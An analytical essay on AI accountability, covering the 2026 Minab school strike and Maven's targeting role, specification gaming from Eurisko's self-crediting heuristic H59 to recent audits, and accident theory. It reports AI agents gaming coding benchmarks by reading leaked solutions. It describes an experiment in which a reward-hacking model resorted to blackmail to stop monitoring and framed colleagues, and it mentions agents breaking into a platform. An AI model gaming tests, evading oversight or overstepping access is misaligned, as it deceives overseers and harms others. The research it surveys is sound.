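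At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school shortly after 11 a.m., while teachers were sending the children home because war had begun. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same totals and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April the local prosecutor replaced an earlier figure of 168 dead with 156, including 120 pupils. Many commentators still repeat Iranian officials' first figure of at least 175. In July CNN quoted Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults had died, perhaps because someone had mistaken the old total for the number of children.

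The school building was once part of the base next door, which the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards uses. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence had gone up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby had disappeared, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

### Suspicion falls on Claude

Before the strike, reporters had described the use of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the company's ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. After the strike, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had relied on AI.

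The first detailed reports came on 11 March. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) described the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports on one screen. As the military planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude ran inside Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

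On the same day, The New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a military inquiry. Officers at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, had worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labelled the school a military target. Investigators had considered whether AI models were to blame, but officials thought that unlikely and saw the strike as the result of a human error common in wartime.

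The two reports are compatible because the Post was describing how the military planned the whole campaign, not how it chose this building. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, since the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. He said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

### The case for blaming people, and Baker's reply

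A week later, Albergotti (2026) took the officials' view further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which analysts choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. They said reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

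Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite images, and even a web search would have found the school. This is a good argument for building such a check, but nobody is known to have used one on this site, so it doesn't show what the tools in use that day contributed. The headline's contrast between humans and AI is also a poor description of a process in which people used Maven.

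Kevin Baker makes a different argument against the fixation on the chatbot in *Kill Chain*, an essay in the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy that The Guardian later published in revised form. He borrows the scholar Morgan Ames's idea of a "charismatic" technology, which draws attention and blame to itself and away from everything around it, among critics as much as enthusiasts. While people argued over whether Claude had hallucinated a target, Baker writes, "Nobody was arguing about Maven".

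Baker writes that Palantir added language models to Maven only in late 2024, years after the core system was working, and that the military can easily swap one model for another. Maven finds targets with computer vision, which recognises objects in images, and with software that merges data from different sensors. Baker thinks even these matter less than how Maven changed the work. Operators used to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Now they can turn a point on a map into a detection and send it to a targeting queue with three clicks.

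Fewer people can therefore handle more targets. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 people worked on targeting. In a series of army exercises called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. For a team of 20, this leaves each person 72 seconds per decision.

Baker argues that the slow steps gave people a chance to notice that a file was wrong. His best evidence is Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts in the air operations centre and reconsidered strikes more carefully than their American colleagues. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. This gives Baker's argument some support, but the British also worked under stricter rules about what they could attack, so the study cannot isolate the effect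 of taking longer.

Baker blames the people who decided to treat deliberation as delay, and he thinks that calling the failure an AI problem gives them "a place to hide". He based his account of Maven on product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, and he admits that a civilian can know only so much about the system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, however, lists Maven and Claude as the implicated systems, and an automatic classification names AI as the main cause, although one of the entry's two articles is The Guardian's version of Baker's essay.

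### What officials said about the inquiry

Later leaks shifted attention to the databases and the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times finding that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

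In July, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had shown users alerts that intelligence about sites in Iran was years out of date (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they wanted targets ready for the start of the war.

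Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

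Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is consistent with most of Bloomberg's reporting. If Maven read an old record correctly and passed it on, the software worked as specified and still helped put a school on the list. Palantir's statement would be harder to defend if Maven had hidden the warnings about old data or presented a doubtful target as verified, but nobody has reported either.

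Some accounts simplified Bloomberg's findings. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause, but the article lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI.

Nobody outside the government can check these findings yet. The investigator, a general from outside Centcom, submitted a report in April. In May the head of Centcom, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most of what is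 known therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may work for the agencies that made the mistakes.

### The record, Maven, Claude and the approval

| Part | Well supported | Reported by unnamed officials or disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database entry | The site had visibly become a school years before the strike | The DIA's record still called it military; an analyst noted the change in 2019 | Why repeated reviews left the record as it was |
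| Maven | The military used it to plan the campaign | It recommended the site for the first day, and some staff trusted it too much | Whether it added anything to the old record, such as a higher priority |
| Claude | It ran inside Maven | Accounts differ on whether it suggested targets or only summarised documents | Whether it processed anything about the school |
| Human approval | Military procedure requires a person to approve each target | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Who approved this target, and what that person saw |

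The evidence on Claude's role is thin and contradictory. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Baker says no language model in Maven detects targets at all. Even if The Decoder is right about the campaign, the school's label was years older than Claude, so Claude did not introduce the mistake. It could still have repeated the label in a summary that made the target look well researched, but there is no evidence that it did.

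Maven's role depends on what "recommended" means. Maven may only have retrieved a site that was already on the list, as any database search would, or it may have moved the site up the order of attack. The order mattered a great deal because the school was closing when the missiles arrived. Airwars reports that many parents had received the call to collect their children half an hour or less before the strike. A strike that evening would probably have destroyed an empty building. If Maven's ranking put the school in the first wave, the software contributed to the deaths even though it did not create the false label. But Iran's navy was a priority for President Trump, and even without Maven, planners might well have attacked everything they believed was part of the base in the first hours.

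Less is known about the approval. Lawyers normally review a target and a three-star commander usually approves it, according to the Washington Post. An optional further step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has said whether Centcom requested it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, though a person who approves a file in a minute or so may add little to what is already in it.

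### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, and killed three Chinese citizens. No AI chose the target. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, had demanded 2,000 targets, and the CIA proposed only one during the war, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Baker takes this account from a book by Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who served in the Kosovo war.

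The CIA's analysts had a street address but no coordinates. They estimated the position from three outdated maps and picked a building 440 metres from the right one. The embassy had recently moved into the building they picked. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it, so checking the coordinates against the database revealed no problem. The military assumed that the CIA had verified the site. On the night of the strike an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts, but he could not name a specific risk to civilians, and the attack went ahead.

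Each document in the file seemed to confirm the target, but each relied on an earlier one, a pattern Lindsay calls circular reporting. Suppose any one check misses a wrong target one time in ten. Three independent checks would all miss it one time in a thousand. But if the second and third checks only confirm that the first one happened, the target still gets through one time in ten, even though the file has three approvals.

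George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". His explanation would apply almost unchanged to Minab. In both cases someone in the government knew what the building was, that knowledge never reached the database, and officers later in the process assumed that somebody else had checked.

In Belgrade the CIA meant to hit a real arms agency but got its location wrong, while in Minab the missiles hit the intended building but its description was wrong. This difference makes the comparison stronger in one respect, because a person can easily get a location wrong when working from old maps, whereas the school in Minab was on Google Maps.

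### Whether speed removed the last check

The Belgrade bombing shows that an outdated record and careless checks are enough to cause such a strike without AI. It also suggests that speed doesn't explain everything, because the CIA was preparing a single target rather than a thousand and the error still passed every review. In Minab too, the military had about ten years to correct the record, and the analyst who noticed the school in 2019 was not working at the pace of Maven.

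The argument about speed is more convincing for the final days. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate the steps, and cites Centcom's failure to check the DIA's data as an example. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. But more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look outside the file. Albergotti's sources pointed out that a reviewer who saw only current images and the old label had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

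As an illustration, if searching maps and business listings took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 people. Comparing old and new satellite images properly would take longer. But the military had many more than 20 analysts, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. This suggests that using Maven did not require skipping the search, although it produced a finished-looking list so quickly that commanders could start the war without one.

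Automation bias may have made the list more persuasive. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew believed the symbol despite data that contradicted it. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, overruled his screens in 1983. O'Connor also cites the Vincennes, but as a human error by overwhelmed sailors "without any AI to speak of". Both descriptions can be true, because the crew erred by trusting a machine that was at most AI in the broad sense.

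If Bloomberg's sources are right, something similar happened at Centcom. But they describe overconfidence among "some" staff and do not say whether those people handled this target. The warnings that CNN reported also complicate this account, because a commander who ignores a message that the data are old is wrongly overruling the machine on that point rather than deferring to it.

Crootof expects AI to magnify old sources of error and create new ones, but she blames the Pentagon. Starting in 2022, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. She writes that under Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Specialists whose job is to check whether civilians use a building might have caught the error however quickly targets were chosen. None of these accounts attributes the cuts to AI.

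Those who think AI was central can reply that all these weaknesses matter more as the number of attacks rises. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI need not have created the faulty intelligence to "amplify and institutionalize" existing failures. This seems right, because software that speeds up attacks can raise the toll of a fault it did not cause. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in 500 is badly wrong. A campaign that attacks ten targets a day would take weeks to reach one, and people might notice the problem in time. A campaign that attacks 1,000 on the first day would hit about two before anyone could learn from the first.

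In this argument, the harm comes from the volume of targets and the small number of reviewers, and does not depend on anything the software learned. A well-designed ordinary database with the same three clicks could have had much the same effect, so Maven's role in Minab, as reported so far, depends on AI only in the broad sense. That would change if the inquiry showed that a learned model had ranked the school highly or classified it as military from images.

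A 2019 strike in Syria shows what such a case might look like. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severed the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the strike as part of an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the analysis cannot show how many deaths resulted from it.

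### More AI as the remedy

After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, reports that the platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

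If the cause was an outdated record that nobody compared with other sources, this is a sensible fix. Software can check thousands of records against maps, business listings and new satellite images, a check that human analysts evidently did not make. Some targeting experts had recommended such a cross-check before Centcom made the changes. Albergotti's claim that AI could have caught the error leads to the same fix.

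If Baker is right that people failed because software had sped up their work and made its output look finished, the repair looks counterproductive, because more software may make the output even more convincing. People could assume that somebody has checked any target Maven has not flagged, and commanders might then ask for even longer lists. Baker's argument would favour slower approvals and more people with the authority to object, while Crootof would restore the civilian-harm posts.

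Central Command could do both, and its tighter procedures for refreshing targets may already slow some strikes. The platform that commanders used in February reportedly warned them that the data were old, and they went ahead with the strike. A better warning from Maven will help only if someone has to respond to it before a strike can proceed.

The military also needs to find out whether the changes work. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The standard way to check is a three-stage damage assessment. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it, while other sources said both could have gone ahead together.

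The new Maven also cannot correct the official database by itself. An analyst who learns from a flag that a naval building has become a school must still get someone to change the record, which did not happen after 2019.

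## Systems that satisfy the wrong objective, from Eurisko to current models

The false label in Minab was older than the software that passed it on. A failure specific to AI should look different, and the strongest candidates are systems that score well on the measure their designers chose, but in a way the designers never wanted. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list an early example under 1982, when a program meant to make discoveries "discovered how to cheat instead". The program was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University.

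### How Eurisko's rules earned credit

Eurisko looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how it collected examples of a new concept, looked for patterns in them, tested the resulting conjectures and defined further concepts. It sometimes also turned its findings into a new heuristic.

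Every concept, including every heuristic, had a rating between 0 and 1000 called its Worth. *EURISKO*, a companion paper by Lenat, explains that the rating reflected how useful the concept had been to the program, for instance how many fruitful ideas had come from modifying it and how little computing time it had wasted. In a log that Lenat (1981) kept of one run, tasks carried the names of the heuristics that should get credit for them, and one heuristic deleted concepts that had led to "lots of garbage" once their Worth fell to 175 or below. A heuristic therefore did well if the records linked its name to good results.

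One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so valuable. After careful monitoring, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. The problem was hard to fix because heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

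Lenat called this a "bug". *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the article Yampolskiy cites, is the source of the cheating claim, but it says more carefully that the heuristic had "in effect" learned how to cheat. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 contained any idea of credit or deceit. Eurisko produced many variations on its rules and favoured those with a high Worth, and H59 happened to raise its own Worth. Yampolskiy's "instead" is also unfair, since Eurisko did make discoveries, including a compact circuit design and a flaw in the programming language it ran on.

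Another odd heuristic was a rule that all heuristics made by the program were terrible and should be removed. Eurisko happened to remove that rule among the first, but H59's fault kept its Worth high, so Lenat had to step in.

Eurisko found loopholes in other people's rules as well. Lenat used it to design fleets for Traveller, a space war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, and won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to keep fighting.

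Lenat wanted to win, so the loopholes served his purpose. The organisers wanted a contest between plausible fleets, and they changed the rules to close the loopholes Eurisko had found. The new rules opened different loopholes, and Eurisko won again. Whether a program has exploited a specification or simply met it can therefore depend on whose purpose we judge it by.

### Specification gaming in numbers

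Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking when a system learns to do it through reward-based training. Many also use the term when a trained model exploits a test.

Let R(a) be the score that a behaviour *a* receives, and let R\*(a) be how well it serves the designers' purpose. Designers use R because they rarely have a formula for R\*. A system games the specification when it settles on a behaviour because R is high, although R\* is low. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures this in its test cases by counting answers with R of at least 0.8 and R\* below 0.1.

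Suppose a town has 100 pothole complaints, each about a different hole. It asks a program to plan the week's work and scores each plan by the share of complaints closed by Friday.

| Plan | Complaints closed (R) | Potholes properly mended (R\*) |
|---|---|---|
| Mend in order of complaint | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mend street by street | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fill holes with loose gravel | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Close complaints as duplicates | 1.00 | 0.00 |

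Given the same specification, a program that can only reorder the repairs will work street by street, which is what the town wanted, while a program that can consider all four plans will close the complaints as duplicates and repair nothing. If the town then forbids false duplicates, the second program will choose gravel. An official who had checked the score against only the first two plans would have found that R and R\* agreed perfectly, and would have had no reason to worry.

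### Measured rates in leading models

The largest recent audit, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, examined 3,810 attempts in which AI agents had passed tasks on five benchmarks, mostly in programming. Language models read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had earned the pass. They counted a violation only if the record showed a specific shortcut, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a link between the shortcut and the grade. A second model then challenged each verdict.

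These results are for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it broke the rules.

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% (12 of 49 tasks) | Fable 5: 73% (36 of 49) | Fable 5.1: 11% (4 of 36) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% (2 of 104) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% (71 of 104) | GPT-6 Astra: 0% (0 of 96) |

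In many of the violations, agents found a reference solution that the benchmark's makers had accidentally left accessible. Other unearned passes involved no gaming. For example, one agent wrote all seven tests a task asked for but put them in the wrong file, and the grader passed it anyway.

The fall in violations in the latest models is not just an effect of which tasks they passed. A model that stops taking a shortcut may fail the task, which removes that attempt from the count. But when Luo and colleagues looked only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them, or 67%. The cause of the fall is unclear. The researchers did not give every model the same access to the internet and to old project files, so they decline to credit better alignment and call all the comparisons descriptive. To check the automated judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts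 by hand. They agreed on 31, and the judges matched their labels on all 31. This is little evidence of how accurate the judges are on the harder cases, where the two people disagreed.

Rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but only 13% in another benchmark in the same audit. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by the evaluator METR, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. METR suggested that o3 may have hacked more on the first set because it could see how the scoring worked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 games and found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A figure such as 73% therefore measures how a model behaves on particular tasks with particular loopholes, not its general tendency to cheat.

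Training also seems to affect how often models exploit tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by reward. The related model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the same tests in only 0.6% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the comparison between the two DeepSeek models only suggestive, since it covers one family of models. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different studies or inferring a general effect of model size from them.

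### Whether rewarding hacks changes other behaviour

Several experiments have tested whether reward hacking on one task affects a system's behavior on others. If it didn't, a developer could fix the problem by correcting the faulty score.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Honest solutions would fail, so the model could earn its reward only by taking a shortcut, which the instructions hinted at. They then tested the model in invented scenarios unrelated to the programming problems. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Its score for such misconduct rose as it learned to take the shortcut, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

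In some runs, the researchers said in the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. Those models hacked just as much, but their misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never hacked. They also tried to teach the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that learned to hack without the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the models without the documents.

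The design supports a causal claim because the researchers also trained models on a version of the problems without loopholes. But they studied only one model, with four or five runs per condition, and used another model to score its behavior in scenarios written to elicit misbehavior. Another team, which they cite, found no measurable benefit from telling its models that hacking was acceptable. The experiment shows that such spreading can happen, but does not measure how often it happens in commercial training.

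Other studies find narrower effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that faked its way past tests, and reports some increase in misaligned behaviour as a preliminary result. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models on a number puzzle. The models that learned to cheat also cheated on standard programming tests, though less often on harder ones. Their true reward stopped rising or fell at about the time the cheating began.

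### The objection that this is a requirements error

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they show a new kind of failure. Engineers have long known that a program does what its specification requires, not what its author intended. The town got the closed complaints it asked for. Lenat let rules edit the record that determined their credit. He fixed this by restricting access, much as AWS did after its outage.

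People game targets too. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A road manager whose bonus depended on closed complaints might also mark complaints as duplicates to close them. In 1981, the fleet that came second to Eurisko's was similar but less extreme, so at least one player had apparently found part of the same weakness without a computer program that rewrote its own rules.

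The sceptic's best example comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to treatment. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from about 18% to 47%.

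The software had learned from data, so it was AI in the narrow sense, but it predicted cost well, as its designers had asked, without exploiting anything. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would have treated them about as unfairly. People could have found the fault without studying the model, by checking whether equally sick patients cost the same. The remedy was to predict something closer to health. This was a requirements error, and calling it a failure of AI would draw attention to the wrong part of the system.

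### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The health-care case differs from H59 and the programming agents because cost was a bad measure of need before any software used it. In the town, closed complaints were a perfect measure of mended roads for every plan an official was likely to think of, and became a bad one only when a program searched more widely. In hindsight that was a requirements error, but calling it one assumes that somebody could have listed every unwanted plan in advance. The Traveller organisers had a year to revise their rules after seeing exactly what Eurisko exploited, and the revised rules still allowed it to win.

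Sometimes there is no written requirement to correct, because the objective is itself learned. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, they scored the good answer higher in only 68% to 84% of pairs, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones. A system that learns to score well on such a model is exploiting a gap in an objective that also came from training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues for similar reasons that reward hacking is no longer a collection of local bugs.

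The claim that nobody wrote the harmful behaviour therefore still holds. It distinguishes these failures from the crash of 2010, in which a person chose the 9% rule, but not from human misconduct, since employers don't write down the tricks their staff invent. Current models are closer to people than H59 was, because Luo and colleagues counted only cases where the record suggested that the agent knew what it was doing. Specification gaming therefore needs an explanation specific to systems that learn or search, which ordinary software failures do not, but much of it resembles what people do when given the same target.

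The findings of Jose and Stastny do not closely resemble either ordinary software failures or human cheating. A wrong requirement in ordinary software does not make the program behave worse on unrelated tasks. People who cheat at work may become less honest elsewhere, but no manager would expect to prevent this with a sentence in the instructions, or to make it worse with documents that excuse the cheating. If these results hold for larger models, they are the best evidence of a failure specific to AI.

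The reply's second claim, that inspection would not reveal the behaviour, is too broad. Reading a neural network's code will not show that it has learned a shortcut, whereas H59 was at least a readable rule, but some other tests can. Luo and colleagues found the violations in records of the agents' actions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that probing models during training gave advance warning. Among versions that still hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high probe scores later reached a rate of 37%.

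Good evidence supports the argument that more capable systems find more gaps, but only up to a point. Of the 49 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, 25 had violations only by the newer model and one had violations only by the older. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 70 and one. GPT-6 Astra then had no violations, so greater ability does not have to mean more gaming. Ability determines which gaps a system can find, and its training and surroundings affect whether it uses them. When it does, the damage can extend well beyond a benchmark score, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026.

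Most of the remedies are ordinary, such as restricting access, keeping records and improving the measure, but testing them takes more work than usual. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route by which an agent had reached protected material, and a replay of the old attempt failed. But another copy of the material remained, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the team removed that copy, the agent did not access the material in new attempts, and in one of them it solved the task properly. Knight Capital could have deleted its old function and been sure that the router would never run it again. But an agent that searches for solutions may find another shortcut after developers block the known one, so they have to let it try again to check.

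## The argument that AI accidents are ordinary technological accidents

If ordinary engineering remedies work even on programs that game their objectives, AI accidents may be a familiar kind of accident, and people who study plane crashes and reactor meltdowns may already know how to prevent most of them. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious accidents arise from interactions between the parts of a system and from the organisations that build and run it.
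2. AI models are parts of such systems.
3. The methods that make such systems safer work whatever the parts are.
4. Therefore established safety science applies to AI, and "risk from AI" is the wrong thing to study.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) come close to defending the whole argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common score for a model's performance, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. They draw a parallel with AI developers' current focus on model scores. They also reject describing AI as a disaster in itself, because doing so draws attention away from the systems in which harm occurs.

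### Perrow, Leveson and Vaughan

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by two properties. Interactions are complex if faults can combine in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand, and linear if their effects are easy to follow. Coupling is tight if one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that nobody has time or slack to correct an error. Williams and Yampolskiy give examples based on Perrow's chart:

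| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |

Perrow argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a system accident, however careful its staff are. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, instruments gave contradictory readings, and operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and acted on that misunderstanding. Part of the core melted. In Perrow's view, reorganising such a plant does not easily solve the problem, because central control simplifies interactions but tightens coupling, while local control loosens coupling but makes interactions more complex.

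Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes safety from reliability. Parts that all meet their specifications can still combine to cause harm, as the trading programs did in May 2010. Her method, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then diagram which people and machines control which others, up to managers and regulators, and what information each gets back. Finally, they look for actions that could create a hazard and change the design to prevent the hazard or recover from it.

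Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the Therac-25 in 1993. This computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Texas, an operator entered the wrong type of beam and quickly corrected the entry. The software missed the correction and left the machine set partly for one beam and partly for the other. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but separate hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses. The manufacturer trusted the software and left those interlocks out of the Therac-25.

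The software did contain errors, so the case is better evidence that the danger of a fault depends on what surrounds it than that accidents can happen without a faulty component. An engineer who examined only that code would have found the same error in both machines, though only one could kill a patient. The organisations involved made matters worse. Kroll and colleagues note that operators and regulators discounted early incidents because they were overconfident about the design.

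The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept such warning signs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells her case, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had found erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and NASA gradually came to regard the erosion as acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that freezing weather could make the seals fail. By then, people who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

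Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Competent people followed their procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to infer safety from past success. That is slightly too strong, since safe flights are some evidence of safety, though weak evidence about rare disasters. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If one flight in 25 were fatal on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38% (0.96²⁴).

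### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers noticed that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, run hazardous technology for long periods without a major accident. High reliability theory attributes this to habits such as constant training, often in simulators, backup for critical tasks, and close attention to small irregularities. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, these organisations also escape Perrow's dilemma by letting people on the spot make decisions while coordinating them through strongly shared goals and procedures.

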